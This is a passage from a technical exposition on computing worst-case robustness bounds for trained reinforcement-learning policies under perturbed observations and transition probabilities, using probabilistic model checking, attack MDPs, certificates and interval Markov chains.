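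For Pmin, Forejt and colleagues choose the action with the lowest value in each state. For Pmax, choosing the action with the highest value can fail when actions tie. In the earlier example with states I, T and B, an adversary with ε = 3 can raise the probability of reaching the goal to 1 from all three states. In I, action t, which mostly stays in I, and action b, which leads to B, then both have the value 1. The action in B that returns to I also has the value 1. A choice based only on these values could be b in I and the return to I in B, in which case the run would alternate between I and B forever and reach the goal with probability 0. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording actions during value iteration and replacing a recorded action only when the value of the state strictly improves. In the example, this rule correctly selects t in both states.

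Another method, policy iteration, produces an attack at every step. It starts with any attack, computes the crash probabilities under it, changes the action wherever another would be strictly worse for the robot, and repeats. The adversary that always gives correct readings is a natural starting point. In the corridor, the crash probabilities are then 0.0395 from position 1, 0.0298 from position 2 and 0.02 from position 3. Going fast at position 2 would raise the probability from there to 0.216, so at ε = 1 the adversary changes the reading at that position. After that, no further change increases the crash probabilities, and the method stops with a value of 0.2238 from position 1.

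An engineer can check an extracted attack separately by fixing its readings, building the resulting Markov chain and solving the linear equations. The computed probability should match Pmax. For the corridor, it is 1 − 0.99 · 0.8 · 0.98 = 0.2238.

Small differences can come from value iteration, which approaches its answer from below. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, value iteration stopped once no value changed by more than 0.001, but it returned 0.7485 instead of the correct 0.75, an error larger than the stopping threshold. Underestimating Pmax is unsafe because it makes α too small, while underestimating Pmin is safe because it overstates the possible fall. Linear programming can give exact values, but Forejt and colleagues found that it could not handle models of the size common in verification.

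### Deadlines

Several of Gross and colleagues' properties have a time limit, such as a collision within the first 100 steps. For these properties, both the most harmful reading and the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

The example with I, T and B shows the difference. At ε = 2, the adversary can choose between t and b in state I, while the policy always picks b in B. With correct readings, the probability of reaching the goal within three steps is 0.162. An attack map that always makes the policy pick b in I raises it to 0.5. An adversary that tracks the time step can raise it further. It does not perturb the first reading, so the policy picks t and the run moves to T with probability 0.1. From T, the run reaches the goal in time with probability 0.9. If the run is still in I, the adversary makes the policy pick b, and the run then reaches the goal in time with probability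 0.5. The total is 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.54.

Value iteration finds the best action for each number of remaining steps. For a property with a deadline, Pmax is therefore exact for an adversary that counts steps, but may be too high for one whose attack depends only on the state. Gross and colleagues define attacks as functions of the state alone, so their worst-case figures for 100-step properties are computed against a slightly stronger adversary than the one they define. A bound computed this way still holds, but it may be more cautious than necessary. The extracted attack is also larger, since it may need a separate reading for each combination of state and number of remaining steps.

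A clock makes no difference in the corridor. The robot can be at each position at only one time, so its position already determines how many steps have passed.

### Events with several stages

PCTL allows only one temporal operator, such as "eventually" or "until", inside each probability. Some of Gross and colleagues' taxi properties nest these operators, which requires linear temporal logic (LTL). One is the probability that the taxi goes to the gas station and runs out of fuel afterwards. Another describes a taxi that has at least 4 units of fuel until it reaches a point from which it always has one job finished, a passenger on board and fuel left.

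For these events, an adversary with memory can change the probability much more than a fixed map can. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of three rooms. From the middle, the policy goes left if the reading is correct and right if it is false, and from either end room the robot can only return to the middle. The event is that the robot visits the left room and later the right one. Any fixed reading in the middle, correct or false, always sends the robot to the same side, so the event has probability 0. But an adversary that gives the correct reading first, and the false one after the robot has been in the left room, makes the event certain. The correct α for a rise is therefore 1, whereas a search over fixed maps would give 0.

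Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* describes how a model checker handles such events by adding a record of progress to the state. The model checker translates the event into an automaton, a small machine that moves between modes as the run proceeds. Three modes are enough here: the robot has not yet visited the left room, it has visited the left room, and it has then visited the right room. The model checker combines the attack MDP with the automaton into a product whose states are pairs of a room and a mode. The event is now that the run reaches the last mode, so the exactness argument applies again. The best attack on the product needs no further memory, so on the original system it consists of one lookup table per mode.

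The policy sees only the room and not the mode, so building the product requires no additional queries to the network.

Events defined over infinite runs require one more step. The model checker finds end components, which are groups of states that the run can stay in forever if the right actions are chosen. It keeps those in which the required condition holds and computes the highest probability of reaching any of them. Once the run is inside one, the adversary gives readings that keep it there. To find the lowest probability of an event, the model checker computes the highest probability of the opposite event and subtracts it from 1.

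PCTL allows one probability threshold inside another, as in "with probability below 0.2, the run reaches a state from which it stays safe with probability above 0.9". Forejt and colleagues warn that such formulas can be hard to interpret, because each threshold ranges over adversaries separately. The worst attack for the inner threshold may differ from the worst for the outer one. A single LTL event is clearer for a robustness bound, because one adversary has to produce the whole event.

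### Network queries and solving time

The construction needs one network query for each permitted reading in each state. If one feature can be off by up to ε, that is at most 2ε + 1 queries per state. If n features can be off at the same time, it is at most (2ε + 1)ⁿ:

| Features perturbed together | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,125 | 16,807 |
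| 10 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 | 282,475,249 |

Checking a one-unit error in one feature takes at most 25,728 queries across the 8,576 states of the full taxi model, but checking such errors in all ten features could take about 506 million.

Neighbouring states share many permitted readings, so a program can avoid repeated queries by storing the network's output for each distinct reading. In the corridor at ε = 1, this reduces the number of queries from seven, one for each pair of a position and a permitted reading, to three. The program can also stop querying for a state s once it has found every available action, because further readings cannot add anything to Ω(s).

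The number of readings has much less effect on the solver. The taxi has six actions, so the adversary has at most six distinct choices in a state, even if 59,049 readings are possible. The attack MDP never has more states or transitions than the environment's full MDP, because it only omits actions. If the model checker can solve the full MDP, it can solve the attack MDP for any ε.

The attack MDP may not fit in memory even when the induced chain does, because the MDP keeps several actions per state and may have more reachable states. Gross and colleagues note that testing a single attack, which needs only a chain, is possible for larger models than the full robustness check.

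Forejt and colleagues bound the time needed to check a PCTL property by a polynomial in the total number of choices in the model. If the property has a deadline, the time also grows in proportion to the number of steps allowed. In practice, the number of rounds of value iteration can matter more than the size of the model. In their benchmarks, plain value iteration took 16.6 seconds on a model with 1.87 million states, which needed 345 rounds. A model with 166,016 states took 638 seconds because it needed 90,861 rounds.

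## What a computed bound guarantees, and on what assumptions

Solving the attack MDP gives a bound α that holds for every adversary who can shift observations by at most ε, including one who adapts during the run, knows the network's weights, or uses an attack no one has invented yet. The bound also covers ordinary faults, such as a gauge that always reads one unit high or slowly drifts, as long as the error stays within ε.

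The bound applies to one starting point. In the corridor with ε = 1, an adversary can raise the crash probability by 0.1843 from position 1 and by 0.1862 from position 2, so a tolerance of 0.185 holds only from position 1. The solver computes values for every state of the attack MDP, so checking other starting points takes little extra computation if the model contains them. In the bridge-maintenance study *COOL-MC*, each of three bridges starts with a rating of 7, 8 or 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, so the results do not apply to bridges that are already in poor condition.

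If a faulty fuel gauge also controls an emergency cut-off, its error affects the environment directly as well as through the policy, so the MDP has to include the direct effect.

The perturbation set must also contain every reading the sensor can produce. Taken literally, the definition by Gross and colleagues excludes any reading that matches no state, such as 11 units of fuel in a ten-unit tank. A broken gauge can show such a reading, and the network will still output an action for it.

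### Errors in several features at once

Bounds for single features cannot be combined. Suppose, for example, that a policy observes two features, f1 and f2, and goes fast if f1 + f2 ≥ 2 and carefully otherwise. The true state is (0, 0), and ε = 1.

| Features that may be wrong | Largest observed sum | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| f1 only | 1 | careful |
| f2 only | 1 | careful |
| both | 2 | careful, fast |

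If going fast always causes a crash and going carefully never does, α is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for both together. Checking all pairs of features doesn't solve the problem in general. With three features and a threshold of 3, errors in any two are harmless, but errors in all three make the policy go fast.

In Gross and colleagues' smart-grid environment, the worst one-unit error in a single feature raises the probability of a blackout by 0.95. A gradient attack on the whole observation raises it slightly more, by 0.98.

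In practice, errors often occur together. A satellite receiver can get both coordinates wrong at once, and a delayed message makes every feature out of date. If the full joint perturbation set is too large to check, it can be made smaller by limiting how many features can be wrong at once. If at most two of ten features can be off by one, each state has at most 1 + 20 + 180 = 201 permitted readings instead of 59,049. The exactness argument applies to any perturbation set, so the resulting α is exact for this weaker adversary, but it does not cover cases where three or more features are wrong at once.

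### When the policy picks an unavailable action

The 2022 definition leaves unavailable actions out of the attack MDP, while COOL-MC, as Gross described it in November 2026, replaces them with the alphabetically first available action. These rules can give very different bounds. Suppose a car can either *accelerate*, with a crash probability of 0.3, or *coast*, with a crash probability of 0.01. The policy coasts when the reading is correct, but one permitted false reading makes it pick *turn*, which is possible only at the next junction. Leaving out *turn* gives a maximum crash probability of 0.01, while replacing it with *accelerate* gives 0.3.

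| Treatment of *turn* | Actions in the attack MDP | Worst-case crash probability | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | coast | 0.01 | 0 |
| Replaced by the first available action | accelerate, coast | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Same rule, with *accelerate* renamed *speed up* | coast | 0.01 | 0 |

Under the replacement rule, the bound depends on the names of the actions. Replacement can only add actions to the attack MDP, so a bound computed by leaving out unavailable actions is never larger than one computed by replacing them.

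In the bridge study, the replacement rule can leave all three bridges without maintenance for a year. Each year, the policy chooses one of four measures for each bridge, and their total cost must not exceed the remaining budget. Doing nothing for all three bridges is always allowed because it is free, and its name, a0_0_0, comes first in the order, so it is always the substitute. Suppose 3 units of budget remain but the policy reads 4. It may then choose to replace one bridge, which costs 4 units, and the simulator does nothing for any bridge instead. An attack MDP built by the 2022 definition would not contain this outcome unless another permitted reading also led to it.

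A deployed controller may use another rule, such as repeating its last command or taking the available action with the highest score. The attack MDP must use the same rule, so if the controller repeats its last command, the MDP's state must include that command.

### Policies that choose at random

The attack MDP described so far assumes that the policy always gives the same action for the same reading. Many training methods produce stochastic policies instead, which assign a probability to each action and draw one at random. COOL-MC originally handled such a policy by always taking its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared this shortcut with a calculation for the actual policy:

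| Environment and event | Probability, shortcut | Probability, actual policy | States, shortcut | States, actual policy | Time, shortcut | Time, actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaching the goal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber, collision at any time | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance, collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

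In Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the actual policy is certain to collide, but the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0. The difference can be this large because the event has no time limit. Suppose a policy's most likely action is always safe, but it makes a fatal choice with probability 0.001 at each step. It survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37, and its chance of surviving forever is 0.

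To verify the actual policy, Gross and Spieker include every action the policy takes with positive probability. They combine the next-state distributions of these actions into one, weighting each by the probability of its action. In their example, the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads from A to B with probability 0.2. The induced chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

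A robustness bound needs one such weighted distribution for each permitted reading. Suppose going carefully causes a crash with probability 0.01 and going fast causes one with probability 0.3. The policy goes fast with probability 0.1 if the reading is correct and 0.4 if it is false.

| Choices in the attack MDP | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely action for each reading | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
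| One weighted distribution for each reading | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| Every action the policy might take | 0.039 | 0.3 | 0.261 |

The first row gives a false guarantee, because the policy goes carefully more than half the time under both readings. The third row gives a valid but very cautious bound, because the adversary, rather than chance, picks the action.

The correct model for a stochastic policy can be much larger than for a deterministic one. Two readings rarely produce exactly the same action probabilities, so with errors in all ten features a taxi state could need 59,049 choices instead of six. The program can leave out any reading whose distribution is a mixture of the distributions for other readings, because randomising doesn't help the adversary. With only two actions, at most two readings per state remain: the one that makes going fast most likely and the one that makes it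 least likely.

The bridge study trained its network with PPO, which Gross and Spieker used for their stochastic policies, but verified a deterministic policy. Its results therefore apply to a deployed agent only if it doesn't draw its actions at random.

Policies with memory require a different change, because a false reading can influence their later decisions. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which makes the model larger. For a robustness bound, this history has to record the observations the policy received, including false ones.

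### Numerical errors

Value iteration usually stops when a round changes the values by less than a set precision, but the remaining error can be much larger than in the earlier example. Suppose that in each step a machine fails with probability 0.0000005, is safely retired with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. By symmetry, it eventually fails with probability 0.5. Starting from 0, the first round raises the value to 0.0000005. With a precision of 10⁻⁶, the program stops there and reports a failure probability of almost 0. If it measures the change relative to the current value, it stops at about 0.25.

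*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the usual stopping rule achieves the required precision on most case studies. However, the output alone doesn't show whether a given model is an exception.

Interval iteration avoids the problem by running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1 in all undecided states. The lower values rise towards the true probability, the upper values fall towards it, and the program stops when the two are close enough. For the machine, the gap after k rounds is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ, so reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes nearly 14 million rounds. This is slow, but the program doesn't stop early with a wrong answer.

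The upper values can stay too high if the adversary can keep the run within a group of states forever. For example, if false readings can send a robot back and forth between two rooms forever, each room's upper value is repeatedly set to the other's, and both stay at 1. Interval iteration therefore begins by merging each such group into a single state and removing the moves within it.

Some faster methods give the same guarantee. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes upper bounds as it runs, and performed well enough in experiments to be a reasonable alternative. Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary method first, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess. This can add little time. On a model of a children's board game with about 22,500 states, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for the optimistic method and 0.015 seconds for the ordinary one.

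These methods give a lower and an upper limit for each probability. A safe α for a rise is the upper limit on Pmax minus the lower limit on the nominal probability. Subtracting two estimates that are both too low does not guarantee a safe α.

### Certificates that a simple program can check

An engineer doesn't have to trust the solver if it also supplies a proof that a simpler program can check. Chatterjee and colleagues developed such proofs, called certificates, for MDPs. To prove an upper bound on the crash probability, the certificate gives a number v(s) between 0 and 1 for every state. The checker tests that v is 1 in all crash states and that every other state satisfies

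v(s) ≥ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · v(s′) for every action a in Ω(s)

If so, Pmax from each state s is at most v(s). Value iteration for Pmax starts with 1 in crash states and 0 elsewhere, and v is at least as large as these values everywhere. If v is at least as large as the values in one round, then its averages over next states are at least as large as that round's averages. The next round takes the largest of that round's averages in each state s, and v(s) is at least as large as that. So v is at least as large as the values in every round, and as their limit, which is Pmax.

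For the corridor at ε = 1, v is 1 for a crash and 0 for the goal. The rounded values from the earlier calculation give:

| Position | v | Average if careful | Average if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 0.0298 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.2238 | 0.22384 | not possible |

Positions 3 and 2 pass, but position 1 fails because 0.2238 is the exact value rounded down. Rounding it up to 0.2239 makes the certificate valid, which proves that Pmax is at most 0.2239.

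A certificate doesn't have to be tight. The values 0.03, 0.23 and 0.25, for positions 3, 2 and 1, also pass and prove a bound of 0.25. But raising a single value can invalidate a certificate. If v is 0.03 at position 3, for instance, it must be at least 0.224 at position 2.

Rounding causes the same problem in software. Chatterjee and colleagues found that interval iteration with ordinary floating-point numbers produced many invalid certificates. Rounding the upper values up and the lower values down keeps the bounds correct, though it can slow the calculation or prevent the two sequences from converging to each other. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides a version with a formal proof of correctness.

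A certified α also requires a lower bound on the nominal probability, and reversing the inequality isn't enough to prove it. In a state that always returns to itself, both sides are equal, so v = 1 would pass even though the run never crashes. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number, r(s), an upper limit on the length of the shortest path to a crash. It is 0 in crash states. In a Markov chain, every other state with a finite r(s) must have a possible next state whose r is at least one lower. The looping state cannot meet this condition, so its r(s) is infinite, and v must be 0 there.

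In the corridor, a crash is possible in the next step from every position, so r = 1 works for all three. The values 0.0395, 0.0298 and 0.02 are then valid lower bounds on the nominal crash probabilities from positions 1, 2 and 3. Since Pmax from position 1 is at most 0.2239, α from that position is at most 0.2239 − 0.0395 = 0.1844.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved their rules correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to generate a verified checker. They obtained certified results for 396 of 447 test problems. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, but producing certificates usually took too long for models with more than ten million states. The work also exposed bugs in their new code for Storm.

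These certificates cover only the solving step. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the software that turns a PRISM file into an MDP. With a trained policy, the program that queries the network and collects its actions could also contain errors. The deployed network must also calculate its outputs the same way as the verified one. If two outputs are almost equal, different hardware can round them differently and change the action.

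### The model and the world

Even a certified bound applies only to the MDP, so its usefulness depends on the MDP's accuracy. In the bridge study, the trained policy has a 0.0355 probability of letting at least one of the three bridges fail within 20 years, while the best possible policy prevents failure completely. These figures are not forecasts for real bridges, because the transition probabilities in *COOL-MC* are artificial except those for conditions 4 to 7, which come from earlier estimates for the stay cables of a single bridge. The model also treats the bridges as independent, although all three cross the same river and one flood could damage them all.

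The choice of ε needs evidence too. The study assumes that the policy sees correct condition ratings, but it cites research in which inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points. A bound for ε = 1 would not cover errors of that size.

The study tests particular misreadings instead of computing the worst case. In one test, the policy receives only three possible ratings for bridge 1, which changes the true rating by at most 2. The failure probability barely changes, from 0.03547 to 0.03542. This coarse scale is therefore good enough for the policy, but other errors of up to two points could do more harm. In another test, the policy's input always places it in the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rises to 0.075. Since the worst case is at least as bad as any single attack, α for errors of up to 16 years in this feature is at least 0.039.

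*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* uses a model estimated from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The model has 716 groups of patient conditions and 25 treatment options, which are combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The trained policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751 in this model, where the highest possible is also 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633.

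These two numbers already give a robustness bound. A false reading can only make the policy choose another of the model's treatments, so no error in any of the 47 features, however large, can lower survival by more than 0.242.

Relying on this bound in a hospital would be unwise. The records contain the results of treatments that doctors chose, so they probably include few treatments that made no sense for the patient. Sensor errors can lead the policy to choose such treatments, and the model's probabilities for them are based on the least data. The policy also receives the average values of a patient's group, and a real patient's values would differ from these even if every measurement were correct. Medical practice may have changed since 2012. The model's developers intended it for comparing learning methods, not for guiding treatment.

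Small errors in a model's probabilities can have a large effect even when its structure is right. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the players win with probability 0.63 with optimal play. If the probability of each dice result can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the probability of winning can fall to 0.43 or rise to 0.80.

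## Bounds when the environment's transition probabilities are perturbed

A robustness bound can also cover errors in the environment's transition probabilities, such as the probabilities of the dice rolls. These errors change which states an action can lead to, or how likely each one is. The policy still picks the same action in each state, whereas an observation perturbation makes it pick a different one.

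Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, define robustness for a Markov chain and a perturbation set that contains whole chains. These chains share the original's states, labels and initial state, and differ only in their transition probabilities. The original chain is always in the set. It is robust for a property φ if every chain in the set satisfies

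P′(φ) ≥ P(φ) − α

where P is the nominal probability and P′ the probability in the perturbed chain. Oakley and colleagues write δ for the tolerance α. Only a fall counts, so φ has to be something desirable, such as avoiding a collision.

When an attacker perturbs the MDP, the definition compares the Markov chains that the trained policy induces before and after the perturbation. Only the probabilities for actions that the policy takes can affect this comparison. If a taxi never drives north from a certain cell, an error in the probabilities for driving north there has no effect. However, a perturbation that adds transitions can make the policy reach new states, so the model checker has to include those states too.

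Oakley and colleagues pose three problems. The first, verification, is to decide whether the chain is robust for a given α. The second is to compute the largest possible fall in probability, which is the smallest valid α. The third is to find a perturbed chain that causes this fall. Solving the third also solves the other two, since the probability in the worst chain gives the largest fall.

### Four threat models

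In most of this work, no single transition probability may change by more than ε, and the probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1. Here ε is a probability instead of a number of units. It can represent a physical limit or the largest change an operator would fail to notice. The limit ε applies to each transition separately, so changing the probabilities at one state doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change them at another.

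The threat models differ in what the attacker controls and in whether new transitions are possible:

| Attacker controls | Structure-preserving | New transitions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected transitions | Changes those on the list that already exist | Changes any on the list, even if its probability was 0 |
| Selected states | Changes existing transitions out of these states | Changes any transition out of these states |

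In a warehouse, a structure-preserving attacker might slow deliveries by putting another robot in the way more often. An attacker who can add transitions might remove a barrel that blocks an open stairwell.

An attacker who can add new transitions can do far more with the same ε. Suppose a robot moves to each of four neighbouring cells with probability 0.25, and ε is 0.3. A structure-preserving attacker can redirect at most half of the total probability, for example by changing the four values to 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.55. If new transitions are possible, the attacker can redirect all of it by reducing the four values to 0 and sending the robot to four other places.

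Oakley and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a 5 × 5 grid, where the robot normally reached its goal within 200 steps with a probability above 95%. With ε = 0.3, an attacker who controlled 20% of the states and could add transitions reduced this probability to almost 0. A structure-preserving attacker who controlled 12% of the states reduced it only to 85%. Because the two attackers controlled different numbers of states, the added transitions explain only part of the gap.

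The position of the vulnerable states also matters. On a 3 × 3 grid, attacking a state next to a hazard did much more harm than attacking most others, and the worst attack that added transitions opened a path to a hazard the robot could not previously reach. Another experiment modelled a computer joining a network. The computer randomly picks one of 65,024 addresses, 50,000 of which are in use, so it picks a taken address with probability 0.77. It then waits ten time steps for a warning. An attacker who suppressed warnings in the first five steps did more damage than one who suppressed them in the last five, which the computer reaches only if no earlier warning has arrived.

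### Searching for the worst attack

To find these attacks, Oakley and colleagues used sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a general optimisation method that improves a solution step by step. They computed the probability of the property in two ways. The direct method runs a model checker on every chain the search tries. The symbolic method first derives a formula for the probability, with the vulnerable transitions as variables, and the search then only has to evaluate the formula. On random grids, the two methods took the following times in seconds:

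| States | Vulnerable transitions | Direct | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.354 | 0.128 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.445 | 125.296 |
| 25 | 20 | 4.884 | timed out |
| 100 | 5 | 12.19 | 3.095 |
| 100 | 10 | 23.69 | 719.918 |
| 100 | 20 | 67.616 | timed out |
| 225 | 5 | 59.32 | timed out |
| 225 | 20 | 290.201 | timed out |

The symbolic method was faster only on the two smaller grids with five vulnerable transitions. With ten vulnerable transitions, deriving the formula took almost all of its time. For example, with 100 states, the derivation took 717 seconds and the search took 3.

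Neither version proves a bound, because SLSQP searches locally and can stop before it finds the worst case. Suppose a run normally ends safely after one step. An attacker can add a transition to a side room with probability x, and one from the side room to a crash with probability y, each at most 0.3. The crash probability is then x · y, which is at most 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09. If the search starts at x = y = 0, changing either variable alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search may stop without finding any attack.

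The drop that a search finds is therefore only a lower bound on the largest possible drop. In the grid experiment, the attack that reduced the probability from above 95% to almost 0 could not be made much worse, because the probability could hardly fall further. But a better structure-preserving attack might reduce the probability below 85%.

### Interval Markov chains

Oakley and colleagues also prove that verification for PCTL properties reduces to a known problem about interval Markov chains. These chains give each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. A transition with nominal probability p has the limits max(0, p − ε) and min(1, p + ε), but if the attacker cannot change the transition, both limits are p. An interval MDP has such limits for every action.

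Value iteration still works, but in each state the model checker must find the worst probabilities within the limits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes an efficient way to do this. The program sorts the next states by their current values and assigns each one its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and raising each to its upper limit until none is left.

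Suppose a robot's next step leads to a crash, to the edge of a platform or to the middle, and ε is 0.05:

| Next state | Current crash probability | Nominal transition probability | Limits | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Edge | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.55 |

The lower limits add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. The crash state gets 0.10 and the edge gets the other 0.05. The new value is 0.15 · 1 + 0.30 · 0.4 + 0.55 · 0.1 = 0.325, compared with 0.28 for the nominal probabilities. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the lowest value, 0.235.

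If the attacker can also add a transition to a stairwell where the robot always crashes, the probability of that transition can range from 0 to 0.05. The attacker assigns the last 0.05 of probability to the stairwell instead of the edge, which raises the value to 0.355.

Each step is exact because the worst average always occurs at one of the permitted set's finitely many corners. A program could turn every corner into an action and solve an ordinary MDP, much like the attack MDP, but sorting avoids listing the corners, and a state with 20 possible next states can have 184,756 of them.

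Suppose the robot in the corridor reads its position correctly, but each crash probability can be wrong by up to 0.05. The worst values are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, so the crash probability rises from 0.0395 to 1 − 0.94 · 0.94 · 0.93 = 0.1783. If both kinds of error can occur together, the model checker takes the maximum over the actions in Ω(s) and, for each action, over the permitted transition probabilities. If the robot's position reading can also be off by up to one, the corridor's crash probability can reach 0.344.

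In the definition by Oakley and colleagues, the attacker chooses one chain and keeps it for the whole run. Interval value iteration lets the attacker choose new probabilities at every visit to a state. Suilen and colleagues report that both assumptions give the same result for properties without a time limit, such as "eventually collision". With a deadline, as with attacks on observations, the fall computed by interval value iteration is a valid bound but may be larger than a fixed chain can cause. The experiments in which Oakley and colleagues measured the damage from attacks all had deadlines. For these, interval value iteration would give an upper bound on the largest fall, while SLSQP gives a lower bound.

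### A bound for k steps

Suppose that, for every state, the total variation distance between the original and perturbed rows of transition probabilities is at most ε. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows' entries. A simple formula then bounds the change in any property that depends only on the first k steps.

Imagine one run in the original chain and one in the perturbed chain, both starting in the same state. As long as the two runs are in the same state, their rows have at least 1 − ε of probability in common. One can therefore draw both next states together so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε, while each run on its own still follows the probabilities of its own chain. The runs are then identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. If they are identical, the property holds in both or in neither, so

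|P′(φ) − P(φ)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | over 0.999 |

No smaller bound can hold for all chains with the same ε and k. If an attacker adds a crash probability of ε to every step of a chain that never crashes, the probability of a crash within k steps becomes exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Ruling out new transitions hardly reduces the possible increase. If the attacker raises an existing crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.0101 per step, the probability of a crash within 100 steps still rises by 0.628.

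For a particular chain, the true change may be much smaller than the bound. In the corridor, though, the formula gives 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143 for three steps, close to the exact value of 0.139.

By the formula, every row must be correct to within about 0.0005 to guarantee α = 0.05 over 100 steps. Even with a million samples, an estimate of a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of that size.

A limit of ε on each entry is weaker than a limit of ε on the total variation distance. With four possible next states, changing each entry by ε can produce a distance of 2ε. If the attacker can add transitions to any of 25 states, the distance can reach 12ε, up to a maximum of 1.

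### Properties without a time limit

As k grows, the bound approaches 1, and for properties without a time limit, ε alone gives no useful bound. Suppose a robot parks in a state it never leaves, so its nominal crash probability is 0. If an attacker adds a crash probability of ε to each step there, the robot will eventually crash with probability 1, so the smallest valid α jumps from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 for any ε > 0.

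Limiting the number of steps removes this jump. For example, if ε is one in a billion, the probability of a crash within a million steps is about 0.001.

Removing a transition can cause a similar jump. In the earlier example with states I, T and B, action t stays in I with probability 0.9 and moves to T with probability 0.1. Suppose only these two probabilities are uncertain. For any ε below 0.1, the run still eventually leaves I, so it reaches the goal with the nominal probability of 0.9. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can remove the transition to T, and the probability of reaching the goal falls to 0.

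Oakley and colleagues' structure-preserving attacker could remove transitions, because their condition only forbids adding them. Suilen and colleagues describe a stricter condition, graph preservation, under which every permitted chain has the same transitions. Many algorithms for uncertain MDPs assume graph preservation.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for safety properties without a deadline under this condition. Let η be the largest total variation distance in any row, and let H be an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run either violates the property or can no longer violate it. The probability of staying safe then falls by at most η · H. The proof runs two chains side by side, as in the k-step case, and bounds the probability that they separate before the outcome is settled.

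This bound can be exact. The earlier machine fails with probability 0.0000005 per step and retires safely with the same probability. If the failure probability rises to 0.0000009 and the retirement probability falls to 0.0000001, the probability that the machine eventually fails rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. The machine runs for a million steps on average before and after the change, and η is 0.0000004, so η · H equals the 0.4 increase. Graph preservation prevents the sudden jump, but a tiny error can still have a large effect if many steps pass before the outcome is decided.

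Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also give the formula H = N/pᴺ, which depends only on the smallest transition probability p and the number N of states, where each state pairs a model state with a mode of the property's automaton. For N = 10 and p = 0.1, H is 10¹¹, so the bound is uninformative unless η is below 10⁻¹¹. An estimate of H for the particular model is usually much more useful. In the corridor, H is at most 3.

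### Limits estimated from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* focuses on a shield, a program that restricts an agent's actions to keep the risk of violating a safety property below a set level. The shield tracks how much risk remains acceptable and allows a choice only if the expected risk afterwards stays within that amount under the worst permitted transition probabilities.

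Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the limits on these probabilities from simulated steps, setting them to contain all the true values with 95% confidence. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action in three environments, including a version of Pacman. For comparison, they also built shields that treated the estimated probabilities as correct. Those shields often failed to meet the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples, while the shields based on limits met it throughout. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measured rates. With very few samples, the limits were sometimes so far apart that no shield could guarantee the required level.

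Samples alone cannot rule out a transition that has never occurred. If 100 simulated steps from a state all lead to the same next state, the 95% interval used in the experiments still allows a crash probability of up to 0.036 per step. If a run takes this step 100 times, its crash probability can be as high as 0.975.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.05, the 100 samples are enough, because the lower limit on the observed next state's probability is 0.964, which leaves less than 0.05 for any other.

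### Errors that depend on each other

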